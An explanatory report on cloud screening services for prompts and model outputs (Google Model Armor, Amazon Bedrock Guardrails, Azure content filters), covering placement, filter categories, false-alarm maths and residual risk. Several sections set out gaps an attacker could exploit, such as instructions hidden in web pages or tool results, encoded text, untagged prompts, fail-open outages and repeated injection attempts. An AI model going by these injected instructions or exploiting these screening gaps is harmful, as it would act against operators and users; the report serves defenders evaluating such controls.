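# Cloud screening of prompts and outputs for generative models: what it covers and what risk remains

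## What screening services do and where they sit

A generative model produces text, images or code in answer to a request, called a prompt, from a person or program. Companies that build products on such models often run separate software alongside the model to check both the prompts and the model's responses. Cloud providers offer this software as a screening service, which compares each piece of content with a list of harm categories, such as hate speech or self-harm, and returns a verdict. The three biggest cloud companies each have such a service: Google Cloud Model Armor, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, and the content filters in Microsoft's Azure.

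Most of the checks rely on classifiers, which are models that assign content to a category, usually with a score. The customer, meaning the company that builds the product, sets a threshold, which is the score or level that triggers an action. The action may be blocking the message, masking part of it, or only writing a log entry.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a bank runs a chat assistant, and a user asks why a card payment failed. The bank's app builds a prompt around the question and sends it to the screening service. If the service finds no problem, the prompt goes to the model, and the model's response goes through a second check before the app shows it to the user. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes the same sequence in six steps and adds that, after either check, a cleaned version (without the card number, for example) can replace the original.

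Screening services handle a blocked prompt differently from a blocked response. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains that the service runs all its checks on a prompt in parallel. If any check finds a violation, the service discards the model's run and sends the user a message that the customer wrote in advance. If the problem is in the response, the service substitutes a prepared message or masks the sensitive words. In Azure, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked prompt produces an error. A blocked response is easier for a developer to miss because the call counts as successful. The text comes back empty or cut short, and one field in the reply gives the filter as the reason.

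Many chat products stream words as the model produces them, which complicates the check on outputs because the user starts reading before the response is finished. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes a default mode that holds back each chunk of text until it has been checked, and an asynchronous mode. Microsoft sends segments to the user as they become ready and stops when its classifiers detect content over the threshold, by which time the user may have read the beginning of the response.

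### Text that the user never typed

The question a user types is often a small part of the prompt. The bank's app may look up the fee schedule and add it, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The user may also upload a PDF. If the assistant is an agent, meaning a model that acts through other software, it also makes tool calls, such as querying a database or fetching a web page, and works from the results.

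Someone other than the user may have written some of the text a model receives. In prompt injection, someone places instructions in a prompt, document or web page to make a model act against the wishes of its operator or user. Screening only the user's own words will miss an instruction in a web page.

Microsoft offers four checkpoints for agents: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checkpoints are still in preview and work only if the customer has set up controls for them. In Microsoft's example, the agent's settings cover violent content in the user's input and the final output, but nothing is set for tools. Because the agent's settings fully replace the underlying model's, everything that passes between agent and tool goes unscanned. Google screens retrieved documents and web search results in some of its integrations. AWS's *Detect and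 filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes an option to check only the user's own words and skip the system instructions, search results and conversation history. This presumably saves money and avoids false alarms on the company's own text, but it leaves retrieved documents unchecked. AWS also excludes reasoning content, the working that some models write out before they answer.

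### Three places to put the screen

A screen built into the platform that hosts the model requires the least work from the customer. Microsoft's filters run alongside the models it sells through Azure, and AWS applies a guardrail when the application names one in its call to the model. Such a screen covers only that platform's traffic, so if one team at the bank uses a model hosted elsewhere, the screen doesn't check that team's prompts or outputs. Sometimes it covers only part of the platform's own traffic. Microsoft's filters exclude audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text, and its agent guardrails apply only to agents that customers develop in Microsoft's own agent service. Google Cloud's built-in screen for Gemini models checks only text, and only in calls that do not stream.

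Developers can also call the screening service directly from their application. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes an interface that checks any text without running a model, and AWS promotes it for use with models from OpenAI and Google. Google's direct interface also accepts documents and images, which most of its ready-made integrations do not. The service screens only what developers send it, so it misses text from a forgotten code path or from a second application that never calls it. It also cannot block anything by itself in this arrangement. Google states that it works "only as a detector", so the application has to serve as the enforcement point, the component that acts on the verdict.

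The third option is a network gateway, a server that traffic has to pass through. It can sit in front of the bank's applications, or between the bank's employees and the internet, where it checks what staff type into outside chatbots. It requires no changes to the applications' code. But most web traffic is encrypted, so the gateway must first decrypt it, a step called TLS inspection. Every AI-specific control in Microsoft's network product depends on that step, according to the company's *Verify Global Secure Access Readiness for AI Workloads*.

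Microsoft's December 2025 instructions for its gateway screen, then in preview, also required a client program on each device. The screen checked text prompts but not files, and worked only with chatbots that package prompts in a particular data format. The feature has since changed its name, but Entra Diff's *Protect enterprise generative AI apps with prompt injection protection* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that setup still involved both the decryption and the client program in September 2026. The gateway cannot screen prompts sent from an employee's private phone on a mobile network.

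None of the three helps with a model that someone runs on a private machine outside the company's network. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI systems in use, treats local use as a gap in the coverage of controls that depend on commercial providers. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, leave the same gap when people run them outside such a provider.

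### The data perimeter is a different control

Companies that keep sensitive records in the cloud usually already have another safeguard, called a data perimeter. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* defines it as a set of rules that let only trusted identities reach trusted resources, and only from expected networks. Identities are people and programs with accounts, and resources are things like databases and storage folders. AWS calls these controls coarse-grained and keeps finer permissions underneath them.

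Google Cloud's perimeter rules block connections from unauthorised networks, even when a thief is using an employee's stolen credentials. They also stop programs inside the perimeter from copying files to storage folders outside it. The rules don't check what the files contain, so they treat a folder of account numbers the same as a folder of lunch menus.

A screen, by contrast, checks the content itself and has no rule about where a file may go. It would not detect the thief, who sends no prompt to any model. The perimeter would not detect a leak in which an authorised employee asks the bank's assistant a harmless question and receives another person's account details, because every identity, resource and network in that exchange is trusted. Both controls can miss an employee who pastes records into a public chatbot. Google's perimeter does not by itself block outside companies' services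 on the internet, and a screen on the bank's own assistant would receive nothing from that conversation.

A screening service receives the raw prompt, including any card numbers it is meant to detect, so where it runs and what it keeps matter as much as they do for the model. Google processes prompts in memory, discards them after the check and lets customers confine processing to a region such as the EU. Customers who turn on Google's logging may end up storing snippets of the text the screen was meant to protect, but without logs they have no record to use when tuning the thresholds. Microsoft does not store prompts for the purpose of content filtering. Ansari adds that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not.

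### What the services look for

AWS lists six safeguards and Microsoft twelve risks, under names that do not match. They sort fairly well into four groups:

- Harmful content, such as hate speech, sexual material, violence and encouragement of self-harm. The classifier has to judge meaning, and reasonable people disagree about the borderline cases.
- Attacks on the model. These include prompt injection and the jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model give answers it was trained to refuse.
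- Sensitive data, such as account numbers, passwords and home addresses. Some of it has a fixed format that simple pattern matching can find. For the rest the service estimates a probability.
- Unreliable or off-topic answers. One kind of check compares a response with the source document and flags statements that the document does not support. Another blocks subjects that the customer has ruled out, such as investment advice from a bank's help desk.

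A few checks don't fit neatly into these groups. Microsoft looks for copyrighted text and code, which is perhaps closest to sensitive data, and Google looks for malicious links, which roughly belong with the attacks. The groups require different methods, so a good score on one is poor evidence about another, and a service that finds every card number may still be weak at detecting self-harm content.

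### The model's own refusals

Most commercial models also decline some requests on their own because their developers trained them to. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how OpenAI, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, trained ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress and guide people towards support. OpenAI reported 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. AWS, by contrast, sells its guardrails as a layer on top of any protection the model already has.

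The two layers fail in different circumstances. Someone with access to a model's parameters can fine-tune it, which Ansari concludes removes the safeguards inside the model, while controls on the platform outside it can persist. An external screen no longer applies once a customer turns it off or routes traffic around it, leaving only the model's trained refusals.

This also affects how to interpret a screen's error rate. A harmful prompt that gets past the first check does no harm if the model refuses it or the second check catches the response. Suppose the prompt check misses 5% of harmful prompts, the model answers 10% of those it receives, and the response check misses 5% of the harmful answers. If these failures were independent, one harmful prompt in 4,000 would succeed. They are probably correlated, since wording obscure enough to get past one classifier may well get past the next,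 and the true rate would then be higher.

### How often a flag is right

A screen's accuracy has two measures. The detection rate is the share of harmful items it flags, and the harmful items it doesn't flag are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. A reviewer can't determine from these rates alone how likely a given flag is to be correct, because that also depends on how rare harmful content is.

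Take one million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a screen with 95% detection and 1% false positives.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All prompts | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The screen catches 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts. It also flags 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its 10,940 flags are correct. On a test set in which half the prompts are harmful, 99% of the same screen's flags would be correct. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore nearly useless without the share of harmful prompts in the test set.

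*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper about predicting rare acts of violence, gives the general rule for when at least half of all flags are correct. The likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, must be at least the number of harmless items per harmful one. This screen's ratio is 95. If 1% of items are harmful, the ratio must be at least 99. If one in a thousand is harmful, it must be at least 999, which at 95% detection requires a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

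*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example, in which one interaction in a thousand is an attack and a hypothetical defence stops 90% of attacks. If the defence also raises false alarms on 1% of harmless interactions, 8.3% of its interventions are justified. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises that share to 47.4%. Checking only the riskiest moments, such as large money transfers, can have much the same effect, because attacks make up a larger share of the interactions checked. If one in a hundred of those were an attack, 47.6% of interventions would be justified even with the 1% false alarm rate.

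Customers can adjust the threshold at which a service flags content. A lower threshold catches more harmful content but also raises more false alarms. Google advises caution with its most sensitive setting because it blocks harmless content.

### What repeated attempts do

An attacker can try repeatedly to get past a screening service with a 95% detection rate. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that all of 20 attempts would fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one would pass is about 64%.

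Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure may be higher or lower than 64%. If a classifier always returns the same result for the same text, repeating a blocked prompt gains nothing. Some requests are also far easier to detect than others, and an average pass rate of 5% may combine a few requests that nearly always pass with many that never do. Both effects lower the true figure, while an attacker who learns from each refusal raises it.

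Prompt injections succeed more often when an attacker can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan that tested strong prompt injections against that model, which is now an old one. They succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. VentureBeat reported similar figures from Anthropic's February 2026 test report on the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, for attacks on an agent that operates a computer's screen. Without added safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

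Figures of this kind are scarce. When VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in mid-2026, only Anthropic's showed how attack success rises with the number of attempts. A long run of failed attacks is weak evidence of security. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that, although 6,000 injection attempts had all failed, someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed.

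### Three sources of residual risk

Residual risk is the harm that remains possible once a safeguard is in place. For a screening service, it comes from content the service misses, traffic it doesn't screen, and flags that lead to no effective action.

The detection rate measures how much content a service misses, at least in single messages, but some harm does not show in any single message. OpenAI has written that signs of risk can be "spread across messages" in conversations that otherwise look ordinary. Google's service checks each prompt and each response alone, without the rest of the conversation, so it may never flag a danger that becomes visible only over several messages.

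A screen misses any traffic that doesn't pass through it, such as requests to another team's model, unchecked tool calls, and prompts sent from a private phone. Traffic can also go unscreened during an outage. Microsoft's content filter fails open, which means that if the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through without it, and the only sign is an error note in the reply. According to the December 2025 instructions, Microsoft's gateway screen instead blocked further requests when it reached its rate limit. Customers need to know which behavior they have bought, because it determines whether the product keeps running unscreened or stops when the screen is unavailable.

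The third source, which is easy to overlook, is violations that the screen detects but nothing stops. Google's service has an "inspect only" mode that logs a violation and lets the message through. The company recommends it for testing, and a customer who never switches to blocking is not protected. Even in blocking mode, the service returns a verdict that another component must enforce. Where a person must decide what to do next, such as whether to close an account, that person also has to review the false alarms. At two minutes each, the 10,940 flags in the example above would take one reviewer about 365 hours, or nine working weeks, and only 950 of them would be real cases.

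## Google Cloud Model Armor

Google released Model Armor in February 2025 and has revised it often. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* list about forty entries for 2026 up to the end of November, including changes that made accurate descriptions of the service outdated within weeks. The service screens traffic for models on Google's platform and, through its direct interface or a gateway, for models in other companies' clouds.

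### What the filters look for

Google Cloud sorts the filters into five groups:

- Four content filters. Hate speech means harmful comments about someone's identity or protected attributes, and harassment means threatening, bullying or abusive comments aimed at another person. The sexually explicit filter looks for references to sexual acts and other lewd content. Dangerous content is anything that promotes harmful goods, services and activities or helps people get them.
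- Child sexual abuse material, including references to it.
- Prompt injection and jailbreaks, which share one filter.
- Sensitive data, such as card numbers and access keys.
- Malicious URLs, meaning links to phishing sites, malware and similar threats.

Model Armor has no separate filter for self-harm. Some of it presumably counts as dangerous content, but a customer worried about suicidal users can't set a separate threshold for it.

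The filter for child sexual abuse material was always on until November 5, 2026, when Google began letting customers turn it off or choose how sensitive it is. A reviewer of an application that uses Model Armor now has to check the settings to know whether the filter is on and how sensitive it is.

The sensitive-data filter has two modes. The basic mode detects only credit card numbers, financial account numbers, US social security numbers, US taxpayer numbers, Google Cloud credentials and Google Cloud API keys, and it cannot mask them. In the advanced mode, the customer writes detection rules in a separate Google product, Sensitive Data Protection, and can also have the service replace what it finds. Google Cloud acknowledges that the basic list mainly suits the US. A French bank using the basic mode could detect card numbers but not French identity numbers.

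Google also maintains several versions of the filters at once. A customer can pin a template to a numbered version or choose a label such as "Stable" or "Latest", which moves to a newer version when Google decides. In November 2026 Google updated version 4, then the latest, to catch more jailbreaks and more injections hidden in documents and tool calls. The release notes include no figures for the improvement. In most regions, customers on "Stable" were still using version 3. Google had moved them to it automatically in September, so a threshold they had tuned on the previous version may now produce a different number of false alarms.

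### Confidence levels and false alarms

Most filters have three settings, named after how confident the classifier must be before it flags something. The names are easy to misread because "High" is the least sensitive setting.

| Setting | What it flags | False-positive risk, according to Google | Google's suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Near-certain violations | Very low | Products where interruptions are costly |
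| Medium and above | Medium or high likelihood | Moderate | Ordinary business applications |
| Low and above | Any slight indication | High | With caution, and not for general content filters |

For hate speech and harassment, Google Cloud recommends starting at High and lowering the threshold for one category at a time, after testing, if protection seems too weak.

Google's advice on the prompt injection filter is inconsistent. Its overview suggests that Low and above might suit this filter, since a missed attack can be serious, but also recommends starting at Medium, or at High for Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI assistant for companies. Google Cloud's *Create and manage templates* recommends High for everyone. One code sample in Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* sets all four content filters to Low and above with blocking switched on, a combination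 the overview warns against. A developer who copies the sample should expect it to block many harmless messages.

A customer also can't work out what share of flags will be correct from "very low" and "moderate", because these aren't rates. Google recommends testing on a representative set of good and bad examples. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a bank would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. A few dozen prompts typed into the console would reveal only gross problems.

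Since September 2026, customers have also been able to write exclusion rules (in preview), which list words, phrases or patterns that should not trigger the injection and content filters. These rules could help a fraud team that routinely quotes scam messages, but they may also let through a harmful message that contains an excluded phrase.

### Templates and floor settings

A template is a saved set of filters and thresholds, and an application specifies one in each screening request. Google Cloud advises customers to create separate templates for prompts and responses. The prompt template should focus on attacks and on users who upload sensitive data, and the response template on leaks, harmful text and malicious links. Separate templates also make it easier to see which check blocked a message.

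Large companies may have hundreds of templates written by different teams, so Google provides floor settings, which are minimum requirements for templates. An administrator can set a floor for one project (Google's unit for grouping an application's resources), for a folder of projects, or for the whole organisation. Teams then cannot save a Model Armor template weaker than the floor.

According to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, a project can override the floor it inherits by setting its own, or disable inherited floors. In Google's example, a folder requires the malicious URL filter, but a project inside it sets a floor that requires only the injection filter. The project's floor applies, so the project doesn't have to use the URL filter. Floors also do not check whether a template looks for sensitive data, so the bank can't use one to guarantee that every team screens for card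 numbers.

Templates created before a floor are another gap. According to an earlier version of Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, a weak one triggers an alert for customers on the higher tiers of Google's security dashboard, but someone still has to read the alert and fix the template. In October and November 2026, Google added organisation policies that can require particular filters in new or updated templates and in updated floor settings. A company that sets such a policy makes it harder for its projects to opt out.

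A project's floor settings can also directly screen standard, non-streaming calls to Gemini models on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google's service for running models (formerly Vertex AI). This works even if the developer never names a template. When first turned on, the screening logs violations without blocking them, and the administrator has to run another command to start blocking.

A template named in a request takes precedence over the floor for that request. Google Cloud says the platform then also ignores its own built-in safety filters. A developer who adds a template that covers only prompt injection could therefore get less screening for hate speech than before, unless the floor also required a hate speech filter. If the project uses a floor and no template, the platform's filters and Model Armor both run, and the stricter result applies.

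### Verdicts and blocking

Templates and floor settings have two enforcement types, "inspect only" and "inspect and block". Google recommends starting with "inspect only", which logs violations without blocking them, then using the logs to adjust the thresholds before switching to "inspect and block". "Inspect only" has no effect if the customer hasn't turned on logging.

In the second mode, other software still has to carry out the block. Google has written that code for its own integrations, such as Gemini Enterprise. A developer who calls the interface directly must write it, and Google Cloud's *Protect AI applications with Model Armor* leaves the handling of each result to the application's logic.

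In the examples in Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses*, each filter's result shows whether the filter ran and whether it found a match, and an overall field gives "match found" if any filter found one. A separate field shows whether the checks worked. Its value is "success" if all filters ran, "partial" if some were skipped or failed, and "failure" if all were skipped or failed. An application that reads only the match field will treat an unchecked message as clean. The sample command in an earlier version of Google Cloud's *Create and manage templates* included an option to ignore partial failures.

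Software from other companies can also mishandle Model Armor's verdicts. Kong's gateway can call Model Armor and act on the result. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* discloses that before version 3.14, the gateway silently ignored results from any filter type it did not recognise. If Google had added a new filter and the customer had turned it on, the gateway could have let through a violation that Model Armor had detected. Newer versions block such requests instead, which is safer but could interrupt a working product when Google adds a filter.

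### Its place in the network

Programs in Google Cloud usually run inside a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network that the customer controls. Model Armor runs at regional endpoints, separate addresses for places such as Belgium or Mumbai. To reach one from inside a VPC, the customer must connect through Private Service Connect, which gives an outside service a private address within the VPC. Google Cloud warns that without this connection, programs can get certificate errors and fail to reach Model Armor.

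Customers can use Model Armor inside a data perimeter built with Google's VPC Service Controls. Neither product would detect that a developer had removed the call to Model Armor from an application, because the model and the data would still be inside the perimeter.

By default, Model Armor processes text within the jurisdiction the customer chose, but some regions lack some filters. In early September 2026, customers in Seoul who enforced this residency rule had only the sensitive-data filter. To get the others, they had to let Google route text across borders. Melbourne had the same restriction until later that month, when Google added the injection and content filters there. The Brazilian region opened in October without the malicious URL filter. Since October 26, customers have needed an administrator to lift a company-wide restriction before they can relax the residency rule in a template.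 This protects privacy, but a team in a region with few filters may not realise how little screening it has.

Google discards the text after each check, so any lasting copies are likely to be the customer's. The logging option in the floor settings records all user prompts and model responses, along with the filter results. A company that follows Google's advice to begin with "inspect only" needs these logs most in the first weeks, before it has blocked anything. The logs are also likely to fill up with card numbers and other private details during those weeks. The customer decides how long to keep them. Staff need a special permission to read the logs, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise*.

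### Documented limits

Model Armor checks each prompt and response separately, without considering the rest of the conversation. Customers could add the conversation history to each check, but Google Cloud advises them to send only the user's latest message, without that history or the developer's instructions. Amazon's guardrails, by contrast, can accept earlier turns.

Model Armor does not decode encoded text in prompts or responses. Its filters check only the encoded characters, although the model may be able to decode them. The filters could therefore miss an encoded attack or a leak of private data in an encoded file.

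Model Armor does not screen audio or video. A voice assistant could send it a transcript, but the screening would then depend on the transcription's accuracy and would miss tone and background sound. A transcript of a video would also leave out everything shown visually.

Model Armor accepts images only as JPEG, PNG or BMP files, one per request, and only at its multi-region endpoints for the US and the EU. At other endpoints, the image check returns "failure". The ordinary calls for checking a prompt or response do not screen an image sent together with text, although chat users usually attach a photo and ask about it. A developer could submit the image and text separately, but this could miss combinations that are harmful only when read together. The service previously skipped images inside PDFs and Office files, but it has been able to extract and check them since November 10, 2026.

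Size limits apply to each filter separately, as Google Cloud sets out:

| What Model Armor checks | Limit | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Text, for injection, content and child-abuse filters | 65,536 tokens | The filter reports "skipped" unless it found a match |
| Text, for sensitive data | 0.5 MB, or about 130,000 tokens of English | The filter reports "skipped" unless it found a match |
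| URLs | The first 256 | The filter doesn't scan later links |
| Files and images | 4 MB each | Model Armor skips the file |

A token is a piece of text of about four characters, so 65,536 tokens is around 45,000 English words. That is ample for a customer's question but may be too little for a long contract or a large set of search results. In May 2025 the limit was 2,000 tokens for every filter. The main danger now is probably that an application will mistake a "skipped" result, which means the filter could not clear the text, for "no match". Customers get less warning about the 256-link limit, because Google describes no "skipped" result for links beyond it.

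In real-time streaming mode, Model Armor checks each chunk of text as it arrives, with no token limit on the whole text. Google says the mode processes chunks individually, so a statement whose meaning depends on several chunks may be harder to catch. The buffered mode collects the chunks and checks them together, within the usual token limits.

Model Armor's language coverage is also limited. In June 2025 Google Cloud listed nine languages in which it had tested the content and injection filters: English, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, German, Mandarin, Japanese and Korean. It warned that quality might vary in others. The list omits Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian, though outside researchers have tested the service in Southeast Asian languages. Customers also have to turn on multi-language detection in the template or in each request.

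### When Model Armor is unavailable

Google's model platform, Agent Platform, fails open. Google Cloud states that the platform skips the check and continues with the request if Model Armor does not exist in the region where the platform is running, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. Google concedes that this "can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses" but doesn't say how often, so customers can't estimate how much traffic goes unscreened.

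A request fails with an error if the platform routes it to a region where the named template doesn't exist. In blocking mode, the platform also reports missing permissions and exceeded quotas. A customer who tests the setup by removing a permission could see an error and wrongly conclude that the platform will stop requests during an outage.

A Model Armor outage would be hard to notice from the chat itself. When Model Armor blocks a prompt, the platform's reply gives Model Armor as the reason, but Google's integration instructions describe no similar notice for a check that never ran. Microsoft's filter, by contrast, leaves an error note in the reply in that case. Customers need Cloud Logging to see the results of any Model Armor check. They could compare the number of model calls with the number of screening records and investigate if there are fewer records than calls.

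When a call to the direct interface fails, it returns an error, and the developer decides whether the application refuses the user's request, tries again or carries on without the check. This choice matters in busy periods, because Model Armor also returns an error when a project exceeds its quota, which is 1,200 checks a minute by default. That is enough for 600 exchanges, with one check on each prompt and one on each response. In an example with 500 exchanges a minute, Google Cloud suggests a quota of 1,200 to 1,300 to leave room for spikes. Google recommends that applications wait and retry when they exceed the quota.

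### A card number and a phishing link

Suppose the bank's chat assistant uses the direct interface with two templates, both set up as Google suggests. The prompt template has the injection filter at Medium and above, and the sensitive-data filter in advanced mode with a rule that masks card numbers. The response template has the content filters at High, the same sensitive-data rules, and the malicious URL filter.

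For example, a customer might ask why a payment failed and include the full card number. The application sends this one message to Model Armor. The prompt injection filter finds nothing, the sensitive-data filter reports a match, and the result includes a copy of the message with the number masked. The application passes the masked copy to the model, which can still explain common reasons for a failed payment.

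The result depends on the setup. In basic mode, the application would learn only that the message contained a card number. It would have to block the message and ask the customer to leave the number out, as in Google's example of a customer service chatbot. On Agent Platform, the message would be blocked even in advanced mode, because that integration does not return the masked text to the platform. If the developer forgot to act on the verdict, the full number would go to the model. In all these cases, the bank's logs may keep a copy of the number if logging is on.

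To answer the question, the assistant searches the web and finds a page about payment errors that links to a fake copy of the bank's login screen. The model repeats the link in its answer. The prompt check could not have caught the link because the customer's message did not contain it. The response check extracts the link, the URL filter reports a match, and the application withholds the answer. In a similar example from Google Cloud, the user loses the whole response, including the harmless part.

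Google's example involves a known phishing site. One set up the same morning may be harder to recognise, and Google's documentation gives no detection rate for either. If Model Armor were down, the bank's application would receive an error and could withhold the answer, but on Agent Platform the customer would receive the answer with the link in it.

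## Amazon Bedrock Guardrails

Amazon Bedrock is AWS's platform for running models from several developers, and Guardrails is its screening service. Customers can set up Guardrails by creating a guardrail, which is a saved set of filters, thresholds and messages for blocked content. It works much like a template in Google's Model Armor.

A guardrail can combine six safeguards. Two of them, contextual grounding checks and Automated Reasoning checks, look for unreliable answers. The other four look for content that is harmful or that the customer doesn't want. Some safeguards come in two tiers, Classic and Standard.

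| Safeguard | What it looks for | How it decides | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct, prompt attacks | Classifier | About 80 in Standard; English, French and Spanish in Classic |
| Denied topics | Subjects that the customer describes in a short definition | Classifier | About 90 in Standard; English, French and Spanish in Classic |
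| Word filters | Profanity and the customer's own list of words | Exact match | English, French, Spanish |
| Sensitive information filters | Names, addresses, identity numbers and similar data | Classifier, plus patterns the customer writes | 17 |
| Contextual grounding checks | Statements the source doesn't support, and answers that miss the question | Two scores, each with a threshold | English, French, Spanish |
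| Automated Reasoning checks | Answers that conflict with the customer's rules | Logical deduction | US English |

### The filters for harmful content

AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* defines five categories of harm. Hate covers attacks on people because of an identity such as race or religion, while insults covers mockery and bullying of anyone. The sexual category includes indirect references to arousal or body parts. Violence covers glorifying or threatening physical injury. Misconduct, the broadest category, covers requests for information about committing crimes or about harming or defrauding people.

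None of the five definitions mentions self-harm. A bank worried about suicidal customers could add self-harm as a denied topic, but the result would depend on how the bank defined it. AWS limits each denied-topic definition to 200 characters (about two sentences) in the Classic tier and 1,000 in the Standard tier, according to *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*.

Customers set each content filter to None, Low, Medium or High, and can choose different levels for prompts and responses. High is the strictest setting in Bedrock Guardrails but the most lenient in Model Armor, so a team that copied a High setting from one service to the other would get the opposite level of strictness.

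The sixth category, prompt attacks, covers jailbreaks and prompt injection. Only the Standard tier also covers prompt leakage, attempts to make a model reveal its developer's instructions. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes injection only as something a user types to override those instructions, which leaves out instructions hidden in a document or web page.

The sensitive information filter estimates from context whether text is, for example, a home address or a date of birth, so it may fail on an unusual sentence. Customers can add exact patterns for data with a fixed format, such as the bank's own account numbers. The filter either blocks the message or masks the sensitive part. According to AWS's *Create your guardrail*, blocked content, which could include card numbers, still appears as plain text in Bedrock's invocation logs if the customer has turned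 them on.

AWS advertises in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) that guardrails help block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. Since 88% is the maximum, at least 12 of every 100 harmful items got through in whatever test produced the figure. AWS gives no false-positive rate with it, so customers can't work out how many harmless messages a guardrail would block.

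### The checks for unreliable answers

A contextual grounding check scores each response on how well the source document supports it and how relevant it is to the question. It flags the response if either score falls below the customer's threshold. In the Classic tier, the answer has to stay close to the source. The Standard tier also accepts answers that summarise the source or reason from it, and AWS recommends it to customers whose strict checks block too many valid answers. Neither tier can detect a mistake in the source, so if a bank's fee schedule is out of date, an answer that repeats the old fee will pass.

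Automated Reasoning checks use logic to test whether an answer is consistent with rules the customer has supplied, rather than estimating a probability as a classifier does.

Suppose the bank refunds a disputed fee only if the customer reports it within 60 days, and its assistant promises a refund to someone who waited 90 days. A classifier could easily pass this answer because the wording may closely resemble the bank's policy. The logical check applies the 60-day limit and finds a contradiction. It can also suggest a correction or identify an assumption the answer depends on, such as that the customer reported the fee on time.

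AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) promises both "mathematical guarantees" and "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses". These claims are consistent only if the guarantee is limited to the logical deduction. Software must first translate ordinary sentences into logical statements, and it can misinterpret them. The 99% figure applies to correct responses, so it doesn't measure how many wrong ones pass. The check also won't detect a breach of a rule that nobody wrote down.

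AWS states that these checks return findings and feedback. They never block anything, so the application has to decide whether to correct the answer, withhold it or show it anyway.

### Three ways to run the checks

The simplest method is to attach a guardrail to a model call. The developer adds the guardrail's identifier and version number to the request, and Bedrock checks the prompt and the response. If a filter set to block finds a violation, Bedrock returns the prepared message instead of a model response, so the developer doesn't have to write enforcement code. This works only for models that run on Bedrock.

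The second method, ApplyGuardrail, uses the same saved guardrail but runs no model. The application sends text labeled as input or output. The service reports whether it intervened and, where applicable, returns a masked copy or the prepared message, which the application then has to use in place of the original. Developers can run the check at any point, so the bank could screen a customer's question before searching its records for an answer. The reply can also include what AWS calls the guardrail's coverage, which is the number of characters checked and the total number received. These figures would help a reviewer discover that an application was screening only part of its text.

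In June 2026, AWS added a third method, InvokeGuardrailChecks, designed particularly for agents. The developer lists the checks to run on a text without creating a guardrail, and each check returns a score between 0 and 1. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* explains that this interface does not block, pass or mask anything. The bank might block messages that score above 0.9, send those between 0.6 and 0.9 to a member of staff, and let the rest through. It would have to find suitable thresholds by testing, and the right threshold for a customer's message may be wrong for a web page.

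The third method offers fewer safeguards than the other two. It covers the five categories of harm, prompt attacks and sensitive information, but not denied topics, word lists or either check for unreliable answers. However, it lets developers test for jailbreaks, injection and leakage separately, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). In the rest of Guardrails, a single filter covers all three.

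Scores also make central control harder. An auditor can look up a saved guardrail's thresholds in one place, but with InvokeGuardrailChecks each application keeps its own. According to AWS's *Set up permissions*, InvokeGuardrailChecks also has no guardrail that an administrator can name in a permission rule. Administrators can therefore control who calls the interface, but they can't use such a rule to require a particular threshold.

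### How much of the prompt a guardrail reads

Developers use tags to mark which parts of a prompt to check. This saves money. It also prevents false alarms on the developer's own instructions, because a line such as "You are a banking assistant" closely resembles the opening of an attack that tells the model to take on a new role.

Tags have a less obvious effect on the prompt attack filter. In calls made through InvokeModel, one of Bedrock's interfaces for running models, that filter works only if tags are present. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* describes the other filters as doing the reverse, since they check the whole prompt when it contains no tags. Suppose the bank's assistant receives the developer's instructions, a customer's question and a web page. The developer's choice of tags determines what each filter checks:

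| What the developer tags | Text checked by the other filters | Text checked for prompt attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole prompt | None |
| The question | The question | The question |
| The question and the web page | The question and the web page | The question and the web page |

A developer who forgets the tags would see the hate speech filter working in tests and might assume that the attack filter was working too. AWS suggests tagging only the question when search results come from trusted sources. A public web page isn't a trusted source, and if only the question is tagged, an instruction hidden in the page would reach the model unchecked. AWS also recommends using a new random tag name for each request so that users can't forge the tags.

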